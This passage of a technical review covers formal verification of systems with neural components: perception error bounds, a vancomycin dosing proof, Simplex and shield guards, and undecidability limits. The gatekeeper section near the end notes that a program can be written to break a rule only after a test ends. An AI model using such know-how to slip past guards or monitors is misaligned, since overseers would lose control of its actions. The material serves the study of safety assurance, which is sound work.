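|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 hours |
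| Grey, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 hours |
| Colour, new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 hours |

Both methods used the same generator for the grey pictures. The new method proved 3,867 more cells safe than the earlier one. Forward analysis alone settled 2,208 of these, and forward and backward analysis together settled 1,105. For the colour pictures, Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided cells.

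The middle column shows that the guarantee covers only some starting states. It is not a failure rate, because a single unsafe run marks a whole cell as unsafe, and a car that starts too close and too fast would crash under any controller.

The colour result also required a simpler perception network, because attention layers are hard to bound. In about ten hours of GPU time, the procedure proved 120 cells safe with the simpler network and only 10 with the benchmark's original one. The original network estimates distances more accurately, with an average error of 0.17 m instead of 0.38 m. A developer may therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one that is easier to verify.

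All these proofs are about the generator. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested theirs on simulated pictures, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee links it to the camera it replaces. It reproduces new frames more faithfully than earlier generators, but a small average difference between real and generated pictures does not limit the largest difference. If an insect lands on the lens and the camera produces a picture that the generator never would, the guarantee no longer holds. A bound on the difference between real and generated pictures could be combined with the perception network's Lipschitz constant to give a weaker guarantee, but nobody has such a bound for pictures taken with an insect on the lens.

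### No formula for a pedestrian

The braking example takes the obstacle's presence as given, but a real car first has to detect it. As with dogs and cats, nobody can write down which arrays of pixels contain a pedestrian. A specification would have to include a person in a wheelchair and a child whose legs show beneath a parked van, but exclude a life-size figure on a poster. People also sometimes label the same image differently, and Bensalem and colleagues point out that this leaves some error that training cannot remove.

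A partial answer is to specify the behaviour of the car instead of the content of the picture. "The car stops before the obstacle" is a statement about distances and speeds, so the proof does not need a definition of a pedestrian. The braking calculation shows that the distance estimate must be within 2 m of the true distance for the statement to hold. Peper and colleagues describe methods called perception contracts, which calculate an error bound sufficient to verify the closed loop. Testers can then check the bound by comparing the estimates with a laser measurement.

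If the network misses somebody altogether, there is no estimate whose error could be within 2 m. The contract must therefore add that the network detects every pedestrian within, say, 60 m, which again relies on the word "pedestrian", which nobody can define. Testers can still measure how often the network misses people whom human labellers have marked. Bensalem and colleagues consider an error rate a relatively straightforward specification for object detection, but it leads to a probabilistic guarantee.

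The braking proof also needs a limit on how many bad pictures can occur in a row, which a test on independent pictures cannot provide. Suppose 3,000 independent test pictures contain no error above 2 m, which bounds the error rate at about 0.1 per cent. At 20 pictures a second, this rate still allows one bad picture every 50 seconds on average. A single bad picture does little harm, because the next picture arrives 0.05 seconds later, when the car has travelled only 1 m. But low sun can spoil every picture for several seconds.

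Some researchers do state such limits. Li and colleagues cite a safety proof that allows at most k missing measurements in any m consecutive ones. If the car can lose at most two of any ten consecutive pictures, the worst case is losing two in a row. The car travels 2 m during the resulting 0.1-second delay, which raises the threshold to 54 m.

### Testing the error bound somewhere else

A bound that testers confirmed in one city may be false in another. Peper and colleagues replace the fixed bound with a statistical model and check whether it still fits in a new environment. They divide the states into cells and record how often the perception network's estimates fall into each range. From these frequencies they calculate an interval for each probability. A program called a model checker then finds the lowest chance of success compatible with all the intervals. They collect data in the new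 environment and calculate how likely the new probabilities are to lie within the old intervals. The result is a nested guarantee, such as "with 70 per cent confidence, the system succeeds at least 60 per cent of the time".

They tested this on an artificial task in which an agent has to reach a target whose position it can only estimate. When the environment stayed the same, the agent always succeeded, and the confidence that the model still applied was between 65 and 78 per cent. When they shifted the estimates by 2.45 units or more, the success rate fell to between 2.5 and 50.5 per cent, and the confidence was 0 in all ten cases. The guarantee no longer holds in those cases, but the engineer finds this out before deployment.

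The test was easier than it looks because Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts, where they could not tell whether the environment still fitted the model. A gradual change of that size is the most likely to go unnoticed. The confidence they report is also the median over all cells, so it can be much lower in up to half of them. Their theorem applies to a more cautious version of the method, which would use the lowest confidence of any cell, but cells with little data make that result too low to be useful.

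A low guaranteed chance of success may also come from a coarse model rather than a dangerous system. In one comparison, dividing the space into cells with sides of 0.5 units instead of 1 raised the guaranteed chance from 3.6 to 99.98 per cent.

### What published guarantees assume

Li and colleagues surveyed how often researchers state assumptions of this kind. They read 104 papers on cyber-physical systems from 2014 to 2024, 43 about verification, 36 about control and 25 about safeguards during operation. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and labelled each assumption by its subject. Some assumptions have several labels, so the shares in the table are out of 637 labels.

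| Subject of the assumption | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| Modelling, including neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints, such as other road users and faults | 19.0% |
| Physical conditions, including starting states and timing | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common guarantee, but papers that guaranteed safety stated assumptions about perception less often than those that guaranteed feasibility or performance. Li and colleagues suspect that many analyses assume accurate sensing without stating it. They also found that papers rarely state assumptions about the neural networks themselves, and that the few they do state mostly concern training or a bound on the Lipschitz constant. Without such assumptions, it is hard to tell whether the network caused a guarantee to fail.

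Many of the safety claims hold only from certain starting states, though the survey gives no count. Such claims are legitimate but easy to misread. For example, two teams could both call a braking system safe when one has proven it safe only for obstacles that appear at least 60 m away and the other only for those beyond 100 m. Li and colleagues recommend that authors report the shape and size of the set of starting states, and how the result changes as the set grows.

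The percentages are only a rough guide. Li and colleagues assigned the labels by hand, and they warn that some assumptions about perception or neural networks may have ended up under their broadest label, which is for properties of the mathematical model. Their search terms probably favoured papers on modelling and verification, and page limits may explain some omissions. The survey therefore covers the assumptions that researchers write down, which may differ from those that engineers check in practice.

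### A proof about drug doses

In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) constructed a proof that covers both the weights of a neural network and a model of a patient. The network chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood is too high and fail to cure the infection if it is too low. It has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU neurons, and it bases each dose on the current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They wanted to prove that the concentration never exceeds a limit, C_safe, however many doses the patient receives.

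In their model of the body, a dose D contributes the following concentration after a time t:

C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

Here kₐ describes how fast the body absorbs the drug, kₑ describes how fast the body eliminates it, and V is the volume in which the drug spreads. The contribution rises to a peak and then falls. Neural network verifiers cannot analyse these curves over unlimited time, so Sirman and colleagues divided the proof into two parts.

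The part about the network is a condition on a single dose. Whenever the current concentration c is between 0 and C_safe, the network must choose a dose for which

c + (peak contribution of the dose) ≤ C_safe.

The time of the peak depends only on the patient's constants, so the peak contribution is a fixed multiple of the dose, which makes the condition linear. Sirman and colleagues wrote the condition in Vehicle, a language for specifying properties of neural networks, and Vehicle translated it into queries for the verifier Marabou. The input domain covers temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C, white blood cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre, ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100 kg.

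The part about the body was proved in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. If the limit is 30 units and the blood contains 18, the next dose adds at most 12 at its peak. By the time another dose is due, all the earlier doses are past their peaks, so their combined contribution can only fall. The same argument then applies to the next dose, and so to any number of doses.

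### What the dosing proof takes for granted

The model treats the body as a single well-mixed volume, although more accurate models of vancomycin exist. It also assumes that the patient swallows the drug. For severe infections, doctors normally give vancomycin through a drip because the gut absorbs very little of it, and a drip produces a different concentration curve. The guarantee does not cover these patients unless someone repeats the proof with another model.

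The argument also requires accurate values for the patient's constants and current concentration. If V is 10 per cent smaller than assumed, each dose raises the concentration by about 11 per cent more than calculated. The concentration may then still be above C_safe when the next dose is due. In that case the input lies outside the domain that Marabou checked, and the proof does not cover that dose. A patient temperature of 40.5 °C also puts the input outside that domain. The argument is also invalid if the interval between doses is shorter than the time to the peak.

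The theorem also has a small gap, because its total concentration includes only the doses that the controller gives. Drug already in the blood at the start affects the first dosing decision but does not count towards the total. This makes no difference for a patient who starts with none, and the proof could probably be extended to other patients, because the amount of that initial drug only declines.

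Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, without checking it. A bug in Marabou, or in Vehicle's translation, could therefore invalidate the whole chain even though Rocq has verified every other step. Sirman and colleagues want Vehicle to pass on certificates that Rocq can check.

Finally, the proven property does not guarantee that the patient gets enough of the drug. A controller that gave almost none would satisfy it, and the patient could die of the infection. Sirman and colleagues trained the network on 50 simulated patients. They wanted to demonstrate the method, so they have not evaluated how well the network doses.

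The method carries over to other uses better than the network does. The Rocq theorem holds for any dosing rule that meets the condition on single doses, and for any positive constants with kₐ different from kₑ. Sirman and colleagues therefore expect it to apply to any drug taken by mouth. A developer who retrains the network, changes the drug or uses a new set of patient constants would have to run Marabou again but could keep the theorem. The patient constants have to come from measurements of the patient.

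## Guarantees that assume nothing about the learned component

In the proof about vancomycin, a verifier showed that the network keeps each individual dose within its limit. A short conventional program could enforce the same limit by checking each dose the network proposes and reducing any that is too large. The proof would then need to cover only this program, and it would still apply if the developers retrained the network every night.

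Such a program is a guard, like the line or two of code that keeps the valve command between 0 and 1. The valve guard can check each command on its own. In most physical systems this isn't enough, because an action can be harmless now and still make a later accident unavoidable. A car accelerating towards a wall does no damage until it hits, but it becomes too late to brake well before then. The guard therefore has to check whether the system could still avoid harm after the proposed action.

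### The Simplex architecture

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proven a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a much faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, delete or change any, and then run a simple check that the result is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program doesn't finish before a timer runs out, the slow program sorts the items instead. The final output is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

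A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can tell whether it is the right command. Sha's solution is to accept the command anyway, provided that a simple controller could still keep the system stable afterwards. This is the Simplex architecture, which Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, divide into three parts:

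- The advanced controller proposes an action in every control cycle. It may contain neural networks, and nobody verifies it.
- The baseline controller is simple, and engineers have proven that it keeps the system safe from a certain set of states, called the recoverable region.
- The switching logic is the guard. It reads the current state and the proposed action, and calculates every state that the system could be in at the end of the cycle. If all of them lie in the recoverable region, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the baseline controller takes over.

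Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight controller was complex and new, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the secondary controller can handle.

### Why every reachable state is safe

The proof is an induction over time steps. Let R be the recoverable region, and suppose that three things are true:

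- R contains the starting state and no unsafe state.
- From any state in R, the fallback action leads only to states in R.
- The guard accepts a proposed action only if it leads only to states in R, and otherwise carries out the fallback.

If the system is in R and the guard accepts the proposal, the next state is in R, because the guard has just checked this. If the guard rejects the proposal, the next state is in R because the fallback never leaves it. The system starts in R, so it is in R after one step, after two steps and after any number of steps, and no state in R is unsafe. (If something could go wrong in the middle of a step, the check has to cover the states in between as well.)

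The argument assumes nothing about how the learned component chooses its proposals, so it holds for any proposal, including one an attacker chose.

A car approaching a wall shows how much freedom this leaves. A planner chooses a new acceleration every half second, and the brakes can slow the car by 5 m/s every second. For simplicity, the sensors are perfect and the brakes act at once. R contains the states in which the stopping distance is no more than the remaining distance d:

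v²/10 ≤ d.

At 20 m/s with 60 m left, the planner proposes to accelerate by 3 m/s². Half a second later the car would be travelling at 21.5 m/s with 49.6 m left, and it would need 46.2 m to stop, so the guard accepts. With only 50 m left, the same proposal would leave too little room, 39.6 m, so the guard brakes instead. It would have accepted a constant speed, which would leave exactly the 40 m the car needs to stop from 20 m/s. At that point, the guard would accept only full braking. Half a second of full braking would slow the car to 17.5 m/s, with 30.6 m left and 30.6 m needed to stop. The car would not hit the wall even if the planner chose its accelerations at random.

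This region is the set of states where the barrier function for the braking car is at most zero. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* (Yang, Islam and colleagues) uses such functions to find recoverable regions for more complicated systems.

### Computing the safe actions

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so it may do something dangerous before it has learnt to avoid it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced a guard called a shield that works during and after training. A program constructs the shield from a safety specification and an abstraction, which is a coarse model of what the environment can do after each action.

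The program treats the problem as a game in which the environment chooses what happens next and the system chooses its actions. The system loses if it ever violates the specification. The program starts with all the states that don't violate the specification and removes those from which the environment can force a violation, until no such states remain. The remaining states form R, and the shield allows an action only if it leads to one of them.

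Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve has to stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the tank contains at least 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could flow out while the valve is closed. Both thresholds come from the automatic construction of the shield, which took less than a second for a game with 602 states.

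Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then cause a violation, whatever the agent does next.

The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or correct the agent's choice afterwards. If it corrects the choice and the agent is rewarded for the corrected action, training does not discourage the agent from proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

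### What the proof needs instead

A guard removes the assumptions about the network, but the induction relies on other assumptions about the guard and its surroundings.

Every action has to pass through the guard. The proof guarantees nothing if the planner has a second connection to the accelerator or can overwrite the guard's memory. Sha therefore requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, and that the simple controller always runs on time. He suggests, among other options, putting the simple controller on a separate programmable chip, where errors in the operating system cannot affect it. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves that the modelled effects of a small agent framework obey a stated policy whatever action the AI model emits.

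The guard needs accurate information about the state. If the measurement error has a known limit, the car can allow for it by braking earlier, as in the braking calculation, but the guarantee no longer holds if the sensors miss the obstacle. Alshiekh and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment with a submarine game. The agent received only the screen images, while the shield read the depth and oxygen supply directly from the simulator. The shielded agent never violated the safety rules, but a car on a real road has to detect pedestrians with its sensors.

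The model of the environment has to include everything that can happen. If the model assumes a pipe delivers at most 2 litres a second but it delivers 3, opening the valve at 93 litres can add 9 litres in three seconds and overflow the tank, even though the shield works as designed. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that physical failures can have the same effect on a Simplex system, because they change how the system responds.

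When an assumption about the physical system fails, a weaker guarantee sometimes still holds. Suppose the brakes deliver only a fraction r of the deceleration that the guard assumes, and the guard starts braking at speed v with just enough room to stop under that assumption. The car then hits the wall at v√(1 − r), which is 8.9 m/s for r = 0.8 and v = 20 m/s. The guard no longer guarantees that the car avoids the wall, but the impact speed is still bounded. An engineer who suspects that the brakes may be this weak can restore the original guarantee by setting the guard's assumed deceleration to 4 m/s² instead of 5.

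Engineers also have to update the shield when the system changes. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) requires the shield's parameters to match those of the environment after each change. It also treats frequent interventions as a sign that the shield and the controller no longer match. Rare interventions don't show that the shield's model is right, because a shield with a wrong model may not intervene before the tank overflows.

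A fallback has to exist in every state the guard allows. Maderbacher and colleagues point out that many papers on Simplex assume a verified baseline controller without saying how to get one, and that skipping the verification forfeits all the safety guarantees. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that an alarm is not enough without a backup to switch to. No guard can help a system already outside the recoverable region, like the car that was too close to the child to stop. Stopping is a safe fallback only where a stationary car is safe, which excludes a railway crossing. An aircraft in flight needs a different fallback.

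If a car's brakes can fail at random, there may be no state from which the car is certain to stay safe. A strict shield, which allows only actions that are certain to keep the car safe, would then block every action. The shields in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) instead guarantee safety with a stated probability.

Somebody also has to write the policy in terms of actions and states. "The level stays below 100 litres" is easy to write this way. "The robot eventually arrives" is harder to enforce, because the robot might always arrive later, so the guard never observes a violation. Adding a deadline solves this problem. Maderbacher and colleagues enforce the rule that whenever the water in a tank falls to 0.12 m, it must be back at 0.3 m within 30 time units. *Follow the STARs* (2025) extends shields to a wider class of requirements about behaviour over time. No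 formula exists for "the car drives considerately", or for most properties of what a text means. A guard can then enforce only a substitute, such as a minimum distance to other cars, and the guarantee covers only that substitute.

### When the guard needs a neural network

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) contrasts two ways of justifying confidence in a system with a learned component. The trustworthiness perspective relies on evidence about the learned component, for example from its training, testing or analysis. The dependability perspective places as little trust in that component as possible and relies on guards that engineers understand almost completely. Bloomfield and Rushby regard these as the ends of a spectrum and concentrate on the dependability end.

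Critical systems have to be so reliable that testing alone cannot show they are reliable enough. For airliners, the target is about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which would take about 115,000 years of testing to confirm. Engineers achieve such targets by understanding why the system works and using tests as additional evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is infeasible to understand a neural network that well, but a guard can be simple enough to understand this way.

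A guard works well when it can get its information from conventional instruments. For example, a drone may be safe as long as it stays within a certain part of the airspace. A conventional navigation system determines its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the drone leaves the permitted area. Such a system has been called "assuredly guarded".

A guard for a self-driving car has to know where the other road users are, which usually requires a neural network. If the guard uses the same picture of the surroundings as the planner, both will miss any pedestrian who is absent from it. Even if engineers have proven that the guard checks every action correctly, it will be checking them against the wrong facts. *Science of Safe AI* points out that the right answers are not available during operation, so the car cannot compare the picture with the truth.

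Bloomfield and Rushby describe a fatal 2018 accident in which an Uber self-driving car hit a pedestrian walking a bicycle. The sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing her classification between "vehicle", "bicycle", "other" and "unknown", so it never worked out her path. A guard that relied on the same predicted paths would probably have failed too.

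One alternative is a simple guard with its own sensor, such as a radar that triggers the emergency brake. Engineers can verify it by conventional methods, but it protects mainly against frontal collisions, and accidents take many other forms. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents with human drivers into 37 categories. The guard also causes false alarms and may brake hard for an empty cardboard box that the planner has correctly identified as harmless.

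Another option is to give the guard a second neural network, trained separately. If each network missed one pedestrian in 10,000 and the failures were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million cases. But Bloomfield and Rushby know of no feasible way to confirm that the failures are independent, and some scenes are probably difficult for any network.

They therefore recommend several layers, as in a nuclear power station, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes if conditions start to leave a safe range, and a simple shutdown system is the last resort. In a car, a guard with its own learned perception could prevent most dangerous situations early and smoothly, and a verified emergency brake would handle the rest. Only the emergency brake provides the strong guarantee, so the guarantee covers only the accidents that the brake can prevent.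 The other layers make the brake's abrupt interventions rare enough for passengers to tolerate.

Designers can sometimes change the application so that a simple guard is enough. For example, a driverless shuttle bus needs sophisticated perception if it shares the road with pedestrians, but not if it runs on its own track.

### What guards cost in performance

A guard lowers performance when it rejects an action that would have been harmless. This happens mainly because the recoverable region is hard to calculate exactly, so engineers use a smaller region that they can prove safe. In an example from Maderbacher and colleagues, a quantity x must stay between −3 and 8, and an advanced controller tries to keep it as high as possible. Their first proof covers only the range from −1 to 2. When the advanced controller selects an action that would take x above this range, their method tries to prove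 more states safe during operation, which extends the range to 4. It then repairs the baseline controller, which eventually extends the range to 8.

The method was also tested on a simulated racing car. The baseline controller steers towards the middle of the track and stops, so frequent interventions would ruin a lap. In 15,000 control cycles, or seven and a half laps, the baseline controller took over between 123 and 268 times, or at most 1.8 per cent of the cycles. The number depended on how many neighbouring states each new proof tried to cover. When each proof tried to cover more states, there were fewer proofs (803 instead of 2,945), but they failed more often. Deciding whether to switch took about 10 milliseconds, and extending the region took less than a second. These figures don't measure how much slower the laps were.

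*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a theorem that links the number of interventions to the loss. In this work, the shield changes the agent's total expected reward by at most

ηΔ/(1 − γ),

where η measures how often it intervenes, Δ is the largest change in reward from replacing one action, and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step into the future. With η = 0.01, Δ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the change is at most 1. If each step earns at most 1, the highest possible total is 100, so this is a small loss. The formula counts only the immediate loss at each intervention, so it suits cases in which an intervention has no lasting consequences.

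*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, 2025) proves that an agent that learns with a sufficiently permissive guard in place can eventually do as well as the best safe policy. In experiments on a standard set of simulated tasks, the guarded agents caused no violations, and their final performance matched or exceeded that of unguarded ones. Alshiekh and colleagues had found in 2017 that their shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones. But Oh's theorem requires a permissive guard, and the example with x shows how restrictive a provably safe guard can be at first.

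A permanent change in the environment can make a shield inefficient. If a new obstacle blocks a robot's usual route, the shield has to correct the robot every time it passes. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead repairs the barrier certificate around the obstacle once and, if necessary, the controller too. In tests on four benchmarks with five new obstacles, the repair always succeeded and took tens of seconds on average, but it lowered the reward by an average of 16.2 per cent compared with the original controller. The certificate also applies to only one controller, so a developer who retrains that controller needs a new certificate, but could keep the same shield.

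## Limits set by logic and computability

A guard can keep a system safe even if nobody can predict what the component behind it will do. Two theorems about computer programs are much too weak to show that logic rules out going further, although people often cite them to argue that no verifier for AI systems can exist.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs stop and others run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved, in slightly different terms, that no procedure can tell for every program whether it will stop. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The procedure would be wrong about that program either way.

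If a program eventually stops, running it for long enough will show that it does. But running it cannot show that it will never stop, because a program that is still running after a year could still stop later.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. Such a property is undecidable, meaning that no procedure gives the right answer for all programs. For example, if a program runs another program M to the end and then produces a forbidden output, it produces that output only if M stops. A procedure that could always tell whether a program produces that output would therefore also solve the halting problem. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether the code has at most 100 lines, which a procedure can check by counting.

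The common argument combines this with the fact that AI systems are programs, and concludes that nobody can verify that they are safe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) defends a strong version for AGI, which it takes to be a system that can carry out any computation and modify itself without limit. According to the paper, no such system can have a lasting certificate of safety, however good hardware and algorithms become.

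### Networks that always stop

Many trained AI models are programs of a very limited kind. A feed-forward network runs each of its layers once, so it performs a fixed number of operations and then stops. Rice's theorem does not apply to the class of feed-forward networks, because the theorem is about languages that can express every program, including programs that never stop.

On a computer, such a network also has finitely many possible inputs, so a program could in principle answer any question about its outputs by trying them all. This would take far too long for images, but such questions are still decidable.

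A problem can be decidable even with infinitely many possible inputs. For ReLU networks with real-number inputs, a procedure exists that decides all linear properties, although even deciding whether some input in a given domain leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete. Nobody knows whether such a procedure exists for networks that may also use the sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic version of ReLU. Bollig shows that a procedure for deciding all properties of these networks in his specification language would also decide every statement about real numbers that uses addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Whether any procedure can do this is an open question known as Tarski's exponential function problem.

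The finiteness argument extends to whole computers. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, accept that a machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so Turing's theorem does not strictly apply to it. They argue that nobody could check so many states, so the machine is practically no different from an infinite one. This is true of checking states one at a time, but a proof can cover many states at once, as when four interval calculations covered the infinitely many points of the unit square.

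### All programs and one program

The argument also fails at its last step, because a particular program can have a proof even if no procedure works for every program. Rice's theorem applies to compilers, yet engineers have proven the CompCert compiler correct.

Some individual programs are hard to judge, though. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds a number that is not the sum of two primes. The program never opens the safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted. Some safe programs cannot be proven safe at all in a given formal theory.

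Developers can avoid such programs because they choose what to build. The safety of brakes does not have to depend on an open problem in number theory, and a developer who cannot prove a controller safe can change it until a proof succeeds. With a guard, the component behind it can even be an arbitrary program, because the guard still limits the command to the valve. If that component might run forever, the guard also needs a timer.

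Gumbau Mezquita attributes to Melo and colleagues (2025) the proposal to allow only finite AGI systems that always halt. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that a single fixed, finite system can be decidable, but objects that an AGI would not stay fixed. The objection uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no procedure can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure. The argument is that a system that modifies itself could turn into any of these structures, so its guarantee would have to cover them all.

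This reply works only if the system's size is unlimited, because any fixed limit on memory leaves finitely many systems to consider. A developer can also require a proof for each modification and reject those without one, so nobody has to predict which modifications will be safe. Gumbau Mezquita counts such measures as a loss of generality, which is fair, since the system would have to forgo some safe changes. But the remaining claim is only that a verified system cannot make every safe change to itself, which is much weaker than the claim that nobody can verify it.

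### Where undecidability does apply

A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a hidden state from each step to the next. Bollig proves that no procedure can decide, for every such network with ReLU hidden neurons and a sigmoid output, whether some input sequence scores at least one half.

The proof relies on storing unlimited information in a single number. Suppose a value p starts at 0, and each new bit u replaces it with (u + p)/2. The bits 1, 1 and 0 change p to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.375, which is 0.011 in binary and so records the whole sequence in reverse. With two such numbers, a network can compare two different translations of its input into bits. Deciding whether any input makes the translations equal is a version of Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable. Bollig also cites Siegelmann and Sontag's result that recurrent networks can simulate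 every Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory.

These results assume exact arithmetic. A 32-bit number holds only 32 bits, so on a real computer the method fails after a few dozen steps. If each neuron can only output 0 or 1, a hidden state of n neurons has at most 2ⁿ values, so the problem becomes decidable.

Language models raise the halting problem more directly. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using each token as input for the next, until they produce an end marker. In Bollig's definition of a transformer, the output is undefined if the model never produces that marker. Suppose a model always chooses the most likely token from a vocabulary of 100,000 and bases each choice only on the last 100,000 tokens. It has about 10^500,000 possible contexts. If it produces more tokens than that, some context must recur, and the model then repeats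 itself forever, so whether it stops is decidable in principle.

A network that can read and write external memory without a size limit can carry out any computation. A Turing machine consists of a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape. A feed-forward network can reproduce any finite table, and the memory serves as the tape. No procedure can therefore decide for all such systems whether they stop. A transformer could use its own text as the tape if its attention could always find the latest entry for a given cell. This would require unlimited text and numbers precise enough to distinguish any number of positions.

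Even then, somebody may be able to prove a property of one particular system. Undecidability matters most when somebody else chooses the programs. Pérez-Acle considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that must decide from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper enforces one of three rules:

| Rule | Can a method confirm every violation? | Can a method confirm every compliant program? |
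|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever a secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Running a program eventually reveals any violation of the first rule, but a safe program can lack a certificate. An example is a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A gatekeeper that never certifies an unsafe program cannot certify this one, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe.

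Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and excluded those whose behaviour he could not determine. Only 1.6 per cent of the rest broke the first rule. Tests that watched the first 8 steps missed up to 30.2 per cent of these, depending on the length of the program. Tests that watched 128 steps missed none, but an attacker can write a program that breaks the rule only after the test ends.

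### An argument from Kolmogorov complexity

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that some safe behaviour is too complex for any verifier to certify. The paper is a preprint and lists no acceptance by a journal or conference. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a million zeros, but the shortest program that prints the results of a million coin tosses is almost certainly about a million bits long.

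Hasan's string x contains an input, the system's output and a policy, and P(x) is the claim that the output satisfies the policy. The verifier is a formal theory T that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list one by one. According to the theorem, for every sufficiently large n, T proves no statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n.

Suppose T did prove such a statement. A program could go through T's proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, and then print the x in it. The program needs to contain only the rules of T and the number n, and writing down n = 1,000,000,000 takes only 30 bits. For large n, the program is therefore much shorter than n bits. Since it prints x, K(x) is less than n, which contradicts what T proved.

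The theorem is correct and closely follows a result that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. But it doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no verifier can certify all compliant cases above any given complexity. The theorem concerns the combined claim that a case complies with the policy and that its complexity exceeds a given bound, and the proof shows only that the second part is unprovable. Suppose the policy is "the output is at most 1", the output is 0.5 and the input is a million coin tosses. T can prove P(x) by comparing two numbers. It may be unable to prove that the tosses have no short description, but certifying compliance doesn't require that proof.

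Hasan also assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, at least a fixed fraction of all strings of that length are compliant. This assumption doesn't help, because the example can meet it when any input is allowed. Some policies are undecidable, such as "the program in the output eventually stops", but this is because of the halting problem rather than the complexity of the case.

Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output. This may be good engineering, but the theorem gives no reason for it. The paper defines certification as the existence of a proof in T, so an output with no proof in T would have none to attach.

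### Safety as a claim about every step

Kang and Kim, whose paper is also a preprint without a named venue, classify statements by their logical form. A Σ₁ statement ("sigma-one") says that at least one thing passes a check that a program can always complete. A Π₁ statement ("pi-one") says that everything passes such a check. Their definition of safety for a program P is Π₁:

for every input x and every number of steps s, running P on x for s steps causes no violation.

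The claim that a successful attack exists and the claim that a statement has a proof are both Σ₁, because a single example establishes either one.

No procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe if two assumptions hold. The first is that at least one program, Q, causes a violation. The second is that any other computation can run before Q without causing a violation itself, and that Q still causes its violation once that computation stops. The proof uses the same construction as the proof of Rice's theorem. There is also a limit on testing, in which an AI proposes attacks and a checker tries them. If they follow any computable rule for when to give up, they will give up on infinitely many unsafe programs. A better AI finds more attacks with the same number of attempts, but its failure to find one still doesn't prove that a program is safe.

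These results follow logically, and Kang and Kim say that they build on known ones. They don't imply that safety is unprovable, which Kang and Kim call a misreading. One finite proof can cover every step by induction, they explain, as in the proof that a guarded system never leaves its recoverable region. The undecidability result also doesn't apply to feed-forward networks, because they cannot run an arbitrary computation first.

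This notion of assurance is stricter than the theorems require, because a statement counts as assured only if a proof of it is available. By this definition, 3,000 clean tests give no assurance about the next input, though someone who assumes independent draws can still use the bound of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate. The Π₁ form fits only requirements that something never happens. "Every request eventually gets an answer" has a different form, because no finite run can refute it.

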